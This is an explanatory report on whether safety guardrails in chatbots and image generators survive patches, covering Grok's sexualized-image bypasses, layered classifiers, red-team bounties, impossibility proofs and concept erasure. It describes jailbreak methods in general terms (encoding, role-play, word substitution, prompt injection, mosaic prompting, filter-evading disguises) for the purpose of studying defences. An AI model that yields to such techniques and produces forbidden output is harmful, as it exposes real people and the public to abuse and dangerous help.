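# Do safety guardrails in deployed generative AI survive patches, and what does the answer mean for testing before release?

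## What guardrails are and what it means to patch one

A guardrail is any measure that stops a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, from giving outputs its maker forbids. Companies build guardrails before release and keep changing them afterwards because users find ways around them. A patch is a change a company makes after release to block a known workaround, and it is often unclear how much a patch has fixed. On January 14, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that its chatbot Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Nine Reuters reporters then tested the new curbs with a series of prompts. Grok still generated sexualized images, even after warnings that the people shown did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs,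 Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

The reporters found a bypass, meaning any case in which forbidden output gets through. Some bypasses take no skill. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets it to produce what its guardrails should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of output, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of chatbot models released that July, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

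The same prompt can fail to get past a guardrail on one try and succeed on the next. For Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), journalists tried a jailbreak that researchers had shown working that same weekend, and Grok refused repeatedly. The AI security company Mindgard told them that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that produce forbidden output. Even a low rate can let a persistent user succeed. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, 100 tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

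The opposite error is the false positive, a harmless request that a guardrail blocks. A company can reduce one error by allowing more of the other, although better design sometimes reduces both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Its successor was harder to break and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

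### The layers

The first guardrail is refusal training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used both real and synthetic conversations, and kept this training separate from the training of its other guardrails so that the layers would be less likely to fail together. The strength of this layer varies a good deal between models. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, refused 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5%.

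System instructions are text that the company places ahead of the user's conversation to set rules for the model. Editing them doesn't change the model itself, so a company can do it quickly. OpenAI, for example, uses them to specify when a model that operates a computer must ask the user to confirm an action, and lists fast updates among the benefits. Their weakness is that they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

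Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or outputs and decide whether to block them. An input classifier reads what the user sends, and an output classifier reads what the model writes. Anthropic found that its early classifiers, which read the two separately, missed attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and attacks in which the model disguised its answer in harmless terms. The company replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. In human red-teaming, where people attack a system as an adversary would, successful jailbreaks fell by more than half. The change increased computation by 50%, which Anthropic then reduced by using a check that needs less computation to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

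Account monitoring tracks patterns in a user's behaviour over time that no single message reveals. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, automatically and sometimes manually, and may then tighten its settings or ban it. Under its access limits, OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive cybersecurity and biology functions for people and organisations it has vetted, and everyone else gets a more restricted service.

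### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol to find a series of weaknesses in another company's live systems and exploit them together, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. The model receives the request after its system instructions. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. Because this one does, it goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which places the content in a catalogue of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk part.

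Sol itself may also refuse, because of its training. If it starts to answer, more classifiers monitor its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. When these form a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Whatever the outcome, the exchange can count towards a later review of the account.

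OpenAI tested the scanning part of this system on deliberately difficult examples. It flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, so the other layers would have had to catch about one in five of the hard cybersecurity cases. A blocked request is not always refused. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that Anthropic released in June 2026, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

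### One request through an image generator

An image generator needs checks on pictures as well as words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks that would apply if a user uploaded a photograph of a real person to ChatGPT and asked for a sexualized version. First, a language model compares the request with company policy and can refuse it. A safety model then examines all the text and images going into the image model, including the uploaded photograph. If neither stops the request, the image model draws the picture, and the safety model inspects the result before the user sees it.

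Some versions rewrite the prompt before generating the image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes a "thinking" mode in which a language model expands the user's prompt into a fuller plan. OpenAI also trained this model to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones, so the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

The same card shows how much each step contributes. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke forbidden images through the standard mode, and the image model produced 685 such images. The check on the prompt would have caught 529 of them and the check on the finished image 598. Together they caught 658, which left 27 for the user to see. In thinking mode the share of images that broke the rules fell from 22.0% to 6.7%, but the checks missed 12.5% of those, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. Perhaps the rewriting removes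 the obvious cases and leaves the ones that are hardest to spot. In both modes, a forbidden image reached the user in a little under 1% of attempts. These test prompts were fixed, whereas a person can adapt. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes researchers doing so with an earlier version of ChatGPT.

### Kinds of patch

To patch ordinary software, a programmer finds the faulty lines of code and rewrites them so that they no longer cause the error. A generative model's forbidden output can seldom be traced to particular lines. The ability to produce it comes from the same training that makes the model useful, and most patches leave that ability intact and change the guardrails meant to block the output.

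| Kind of patch | Layer it touches | How it differs from a software patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a phrase | Input check | Stops one wording, while the model can still produce the output |
| Retraining a classifier | Input or output classifier | Changes a statistical judgement about a type of request, with some errors left on both sides |
| Further training of the model | Refusal training | Shifts behaviour across many requests at once, including some that nobody meant to change |
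| Changing instructions | System instructions | Adds a rule that the model may fail to follow |
| Removing a feature | The product around the model | Closes one route completely, though other routes to the same output may stay open |
| Restricting who may use it | Access limits | Reduces the number of people who can reach the output and leaves the output itself available |

Blocking a phrase is the crudest of these, and it can let through a user who rewords the request or block an innocent user who needs the phrase. More sophisticated repairs run the same two risks. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. They collected requests that small open models had wrongly answered, applied four steering methods, and then tried both reworded versions of each request and harmless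 prompts that shared its vocabulary or structure. Before any repair, one model from Google, Gemma 4B, refused 18% of the harmful prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. Two of the methods raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts to about 87%, but the model still answered 87% of the harmless prompts under one method and only 28% under the other. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have rated the two methods as equal. Commercial products rely on other kinds of patch and much larger models, so these figures may not transfer, but the reason for measuring both errors still applies.

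Retraining a classifier for Fable 5 produced a milder form of the same trade-off. After researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Part of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably innocent requests, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly too far reaches only those and nothing dangerous.

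Further training is harder to target precisely. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data in areas of biology where earlier models had refused too little or too much. In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%.

Removing a feature comes closest to a software patch, because code can switch off an editing tool permanently. xAI's January 2026 fix was of this type, but its scope depended on its wording. The statement Bloomberg quoted covered the Grok account on X and the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing. It did not cover other kinds of sexualized images or images from other parts of the product.

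### Four senses in which a guardrail can survive a patch

When a company says it has fixed a bypass and a researcher says the bypass is still there, both may be right, because "fixed" can mean at least four things.

*Prompt-level survival* means that the guardrail still blocks the prompt or technique that someone reported. This is the easiest level to check because the company can run the reported attack again, many times if the result varies. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 is a claim about this level.

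*Variant-level survival* means that the guardrail also blocks reworded or slightly altered forms of the patched jailbreak. For example, Canesse and colleagues generated 19 variants of every harmful prompt, including paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and versions with changed punctuation or spelling. A fix can pass at prompt level while its survival at variant level remains doubtful. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported several universal jailbreaks in the cybersecurity domain. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those specific jailbreaks, but says the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

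*Output-level survival* requires the guardrail to block a whole class of output however a user tries to get it, whether through a new jailbreak, a different feature or a plain request that nobody had thought to try. Most people would expect this of a chatbot whose maker promises that it will not undress photographs of strangers, and Grok failed this standard in the Reuters test. A single counterexample disproves output-level survival, but testers cannot prove it however many attacks fail, so they can only report how hard they tried. Anthropic, for instance, reports that 1,700 hours of red-teaming on its newer classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

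*Version-level survival* means that the protection carries over when the company replaces the model. This isn't guaranteed, because the new model has gone through new training. Some guardrails can't carry over unchanged. For example, OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Refusals can also weaken. On a set of difficult prompts asking for gore, with the outer layers switched off, GPT-5.4 avoided forbidden output 83% of the time, GPT-5.5 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71%. Companies guard against such losses with regression tests, which replay old attacks against the new model. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Replaying old prompts shows whether prompt-level protection has carried over, but testers have to write new variants to learn whether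 protection against variants has too.

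## The view that patches leave the fault in place

Most patches leave the model's underlying ability intact, so some researchers conclude that variants will keep getting through, whatever the company fixes. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, a post from July 2026, accepts that guardrails reduce risk but argues that they "do not remove the underlying capabilities". The same jailbreak worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, and the two products made noticeably different kinds of forbidden image from a prompt that named no subject. Mindgard concluded that these tendencies come from each model's training and that guardrails only hide them.

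A slightly altered prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix, so Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model. Mindgard was guessing from outside, and the failure doesn't show which layer OpenAI changed, because retraining that generalised poorly would fail in the same way. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing tests of the image model from before and after the fix, with the outer checks switched off. Mindgard sells red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need outside testers.

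Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who had no part in Mindgard's research, similarly called the problem "a game of cat and mouse" in a BBC report that the news site MyJoyOnline republished. She said that methods of getting round protections grow more sophisticated as the protections improve, partly because models do not understand intent or context. Her description suggests that protections can get better, but that no patch will permanently stop people from getting round them.

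### Why variants get through

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a more specific explanation, tracing jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots.

Researchers call one such fault competing objectives. A developer trains a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction. One class of attack constrained the form of the reply, and GPT-4 then gave advice it would normally withhold. It gave none when the researchers reversed the constraints.

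The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more languages, formats and styles than its safety training, which uses a much smaller set of examples. The model can therefore handle requests in forms that its safety training never included, and it may answer them because it has not learned to refuse requests in those forms.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on these two ideas against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, after both companies had already updated their models against known jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the forbidden requests, including all 32 that the researchers had drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. The researchers counted any answer that stayed on topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both models have long since been replaced, so the figures have dated more than the argument has. Making a model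 larger does not resolve the competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. It may even widen the mismatch if the model's abilities grow faster than its safety training.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second idea to combinations. It hypothesizes that techniques a model blocks one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. If so, a company that patches techniques one by one falls behind quickly, since ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three.

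A separate filter avoids some of these problems but creates another. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), adding a filter is far cheaper than retraining, which makes it an attractive way to fix a jailbreak found after launch. But the filter has to be smaller and quicker than the model, or it would make every request slower and more expensive. As a result, the two can interpret the same prompt differently. In October 2025 a team led by Jaiden Fairoze of the University of California, Berkeley, reported disguising requests so that the filters on several commercial chatbots could not interpret them, but the models behind the filters could, and answered them. Wei and colleagues had already argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

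The same request can also be worded in many ways. If ten words in a request each have three interchangeable options, the request has 59,049 wordings, even without changes to its order, language or setting. A company usually builds its patch from the few it has seen. Retraining generalises beyond those examples, but the model can learn the wrong feature, such as a phrase that the reported prompts happened to share. Image researchers have met this problem when removing concepts from models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) proposes a method meant to target a concept's meaning, because removal tied to particular words can fail when a user substitutes a synonym.

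### What the impossibility proofs establish

Mechanisms like these explain why many patches fail. Several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that guardrails of a certain kind can never be complete.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered filters that judge text by its meaning. They began with programs, since chatbots write code. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious, so no filter can classify all programs correctly. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem, which concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, does not strictly apply to real computers, although virus detection remains hard in practice.

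Their second result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask a model to encode its answer with any reversible scheme, and knows how to decode it. Any innocent-looking answer might then be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer cannot distinguish the two, so it has to allow everything or block everything. The proof assumes that the model carries out every such encoding correctly, which models in 2023 often failed to do.

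The result also assumes a filter that reads only the output, so it does not cover Anthropic's newer classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request, or OpenAI's monitors of internal activations. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that both types of defence fall outside the result, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of activation monitors.

In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack, mosaic prompting, which is harder to defend against. A user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards, so no single exchange contains anything to block. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so the method is least useful to a novice. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

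*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gap in computation between a filter and a model can let harmful prompts through. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take little effort to create but a fixed amount of computation to solve. A request locked inside such a puzzle looks random to anyone without the time to solve it. If the model has enough time and the filter does not, the filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which is widely believed but unproven. It also requires that the filter run significantly faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals.

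The theorem shows only that there are some models no such filter can protect. Quanta Magazine goes further in its summary, saying that the result should hold for any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. They acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum blockchain contracts that had once seemed merely theoretical. Fairoze's experiment also produced a simpler version of the same gap in commercial products.

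Ball and colleagues prove a companion result for output filters, which holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself, as with a business plan that does damage only once someone carries it out. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The result is therefore a weaker argument against checks for nudity or gore, which are visible in the finished picture.

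The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the broadest claim. It announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The proof is less conclusive than the announcement. Vassilev shows that a guardrail cannot verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that could output a given forbidden prompt. But a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying that statement, and a guardrail that blocked every prompt could not be bypassed. To apply the theorem to jailbreaks, Vassilev needs a further argument about useful guardrails, which the proof does not contain.

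He does give informal reasons that don't depend on the theorem. Human language is ambiguous, and current models accept prompts so long that no organisation could test every possibility. His practical advice is also less pessimistic than the claim. The proof doesn't show how to find a bypass, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. Vassilev therefore recommends constantly searching for weaknesses and continuously releasing updates, until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.

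All these results concern checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked at training the model itself to behave well. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's distribution over possible texts, P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α very small. But each sentence of a prompt is also evidence about which part is more likely to have produced the text so far. A sentence typical of the bad part shifts the odds towards it, by an amount that depends on β, a measure of how different the two parts are. After enough such sentences the bad part dominates, however small α was at the start. Wolf and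 colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is sufficient:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The remaining term, ε, sets how closely the model's average behaviour must approach that of the bad part. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β at 10, raising log 1/α from 18 to 30 makes the bad part about 160,000 times rarer but adds just over one sentence to the prompt.

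To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 (trained it further on a small set of examples) to show an undesirable trait. They then used text from the copy to prompt the normal chat version. The chat model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one more sentence. The copy stood in for the bad part of the model, which nobody can extract from a real model. They tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangerous technical help. It also included no filter that might detect the strange prompt. The theorem does not apply to a behaviour whose probability is exactly zero, and this exception matters for the choice of remedy.

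### Removing the ability before launch

If the fault lies in what the model can do, the natural remedy is to take that ability away before release. OpenAI tried this with DALL·E 2, an early image generator, by removing graphic and explicit pictures from its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women, which OpenAI then had to correct for.

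The most thorough test of the remedy concerns child sexual abuse material. Removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may combine them. Child-safety organisations have therefore recommended keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such filtering would work.

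They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children. The best found 94% of them, so it would still miss millions in a dataset of billions, and it wrongly flagged 35% of the images without a child. They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also requires the model to combine two concepts. Human raters judged the results.

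Filtering made the target image only slightly harder to produce. A user of a filtered model needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of getting it, which corresponds to success on a little over a fifth of attempts. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary for the German research centre CISPA, where Creţu works, puts the extra effort at up to about ten prompts. Raters judged the children in images from filtered models to be at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also had side effects on other images. With one dataset the model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and with both the women it drew as mothers looked older.

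Creţu and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on images of children. This reduced the number of prompts needed to within one of the number for the unfiltered models. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up, but the owner of a closed model can refuse to allow it.

They tested what perfect filtering would achieve by prompting an open image model for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. The test used one character and a modest number of prompts, but it suggests that complete removal could protect a closed model, though current detection methods are too inaccurate to achieve it.

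Concept erasure is a cheaper way to reach the same goal than training a new model on filtered data. A developer alters a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or type of content. Results so far are mixed. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites evaluations in which many erased models kept traces of the concept. *AEGIS* (2026) measured how far erasure had changed a model's response to nudity and related terms, and found that targeting a single related term could not remove everything the model had learned about the concept. According to *VisualErase* (2026), even defences hardened against hostile prompts concentrate on text, and an attack that uses no text can still recover the image.

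Erasure can also wear off without any attack. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that an erased concept could return when people fine-tuned the model for ordinary purposes, such as learning a new style or subject, even when the training was unrelated to it. They traced part of the problem to attention heads, the components that relate parts of the input to one another. Some heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning, and in erased models these heads drifted back towards their original behaviour. The researchers' method leaves those heads alone and erases elsewhere, which made the concept harder to recover under several kinds of fine-tuning.

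Newer methods also do better against deliberate attacks. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports how often a classifier could recognise an erased object or style again after an attack. The rate was between 21% and 43% for older methods. For the paper's new method, it was 9.4% under one attack and 7.0% under another. Two other methods designed to resist attack cut the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts to about 52%, whereas the new method kept it at 81%. Both attacks interfere with an image while the model is still forming it. A customer typing into a commercial app normally cannot do this, so the recovery rates are more worrying for open-weight models than for closed products.

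Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, whereas a commercial generator would combine it with refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. Ten extra prompts are a trivial obstacle when filtering is the only defence. They might matter more if each failed attempt brought an account closer to a ban, although a determined user can open several accounts. Researchers could test this by adding the same guardrails to a filtered and an unfiltered model and comparing how many prompts and accounts an attacker needs for each.

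## The view that layered safeguards and fast repairs make misuse hard enough

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that they cannot make a model jailbreak-proof. They judge a guardrail by how much time and skill an attacker needs, and how much risk they must take, to get past it. Anthropic says in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks "slow and costly" enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

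This reasoning works best for harms that take many steps. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and expects a novice attempting a biological weapon to need repeated help when things go wrong. An attacker who has to find a new jailbreak at every step does more work, gets worse results and gives the company more chances to ban the account. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, roughly models this effect by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step process is about 0.6%. This calculation does not apply to a universal jailbreak, because the attacker finds it once and can use it at every step. Both companies therefore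 concentrate on universal jailbreaks and treat narrow ones as less urgent.

Anthropic calls its combination of imperfect layers "defense in depth". If layers fail independently, their error rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, the check on the prompt missed 23% of the forbidden images and the check on the finished picture missed 13%. Independent errors would have let through about 20 of the 685 images, which is fairly close to the actual 27. But the test used fixed prompts, whereas an attacker who can see what gets blocked will search for requests that defeat both layers.

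OpenAI tries to run that search itself before attackers do. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as its 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the guardrails on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, and after OpenAI's fixes it never succeeded. Four outside firms also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before launch.

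The UK's AI Security Institute had more success than any of these tests would suggest, finding universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. While working, the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' outputs, which a real attacker cannot. An outsider would probably need longer, but the result doesn't show how much longer.

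### How a constitutional classifier is built

Anthropic's main barrier against universal jailbreaks is the constitutional classifier. It is named for its constitution, a list of plain-language rules on what content the company allows and forbids. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of rules allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the rules on permitted content, the classifier would block too much.

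A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, separately and in combination. They also give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and have it generate new attacks. The classifier can therefore learn from many wordings that no user has tried yet, unlike a patch built from a few reported prompts.

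Next, the researchers fine-tune two language models on this material and on a pool of harmless text. One becomes the input classifier, and its training includes attempts to set up a private code that would disguise the answer. The other becomes the output classifier, which works while the main model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, its score combines two quantities:

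score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At the start, every token contributes to what the classifier learns, which keeps training stable. By the end, the score can rise but never fall. This suits a live chat, where the company cannot take back words the user has already read.

Finally, the researchers set a threshold for each classifier. They try many combinations, discard those that produce too many false positives and keep the one that catches the most jailbreaks. Once deployed, the system blocks a request that crosses the input threshold and cuts off an answer that crosses the output threshold. To cover a new kind of attack or harm, the company edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

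Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from their human red-teaming. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because the attackers had reworded the forbidden questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

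### The trials of 2025

The human red-teaming was a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and none matched that model's detail on more than five questions.

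The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned marks for their length. A software error caused one apparent universal jailbreak by continuing to send text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Attackers can exploit a failure in any part of a product, so the error is a reason to test the whole product as well as the classifier.

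This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could hardly have released it. The improved version, which cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4%, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But the tests of that version used automatically generated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. The paper's evidence from human attackers therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with the low false-positive rate.

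The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target on his weblog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reasoning about long processes is a partial reply, since a few answers are of limited use to someone who needs help at every step. The reply is weaker if the attacker is an expert who is stuck on one step.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline. The most effective methods included encoding the text,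 role-play, replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, which plants instructions that override the original ones. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them and investigated persistent users. Both points are fair, but only the first attacker has to spend thousands of hours finding a universal jailbreak. Anyone the finder shares it with can use it without that work until the company fixes it, so the argument that jailbreaks take too much effort depends on quick repairs.

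### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in stages and gives a count of high-risk vulnerabilities at each stage. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Computation relative to the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
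|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the saving in the last row comes from the probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running its Claude Opus 4 model.

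The drop in cost is much clearer than the differences in strength between the newer systems. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which isn't enough evidence to show that it is stronger than the two before it. Even at the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed.

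The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaking a model may also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Such a model would be a poor guide for an attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But companies can't rely on this effect, because the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

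### The safety margin and its price

As a further protection for Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifier's threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and clearly dangerous ones score above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would block those and little else, but a dangerous request could get through if a disguise lowered its score by 0.1. At a threshold of 0.4, the same disguise would help only requests that would otherwise score between 0.4 and 0.5, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

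A minor bypass then gets the attacker something that was not dangerous. The margin does not stop a disguise that makes a dangerous request look clearly innocent, and a universal jailbreak can disguise requests this way across a whole subject. When Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that it would restore access to Fable 5, it judged that every jailbreak reported by then was minor.

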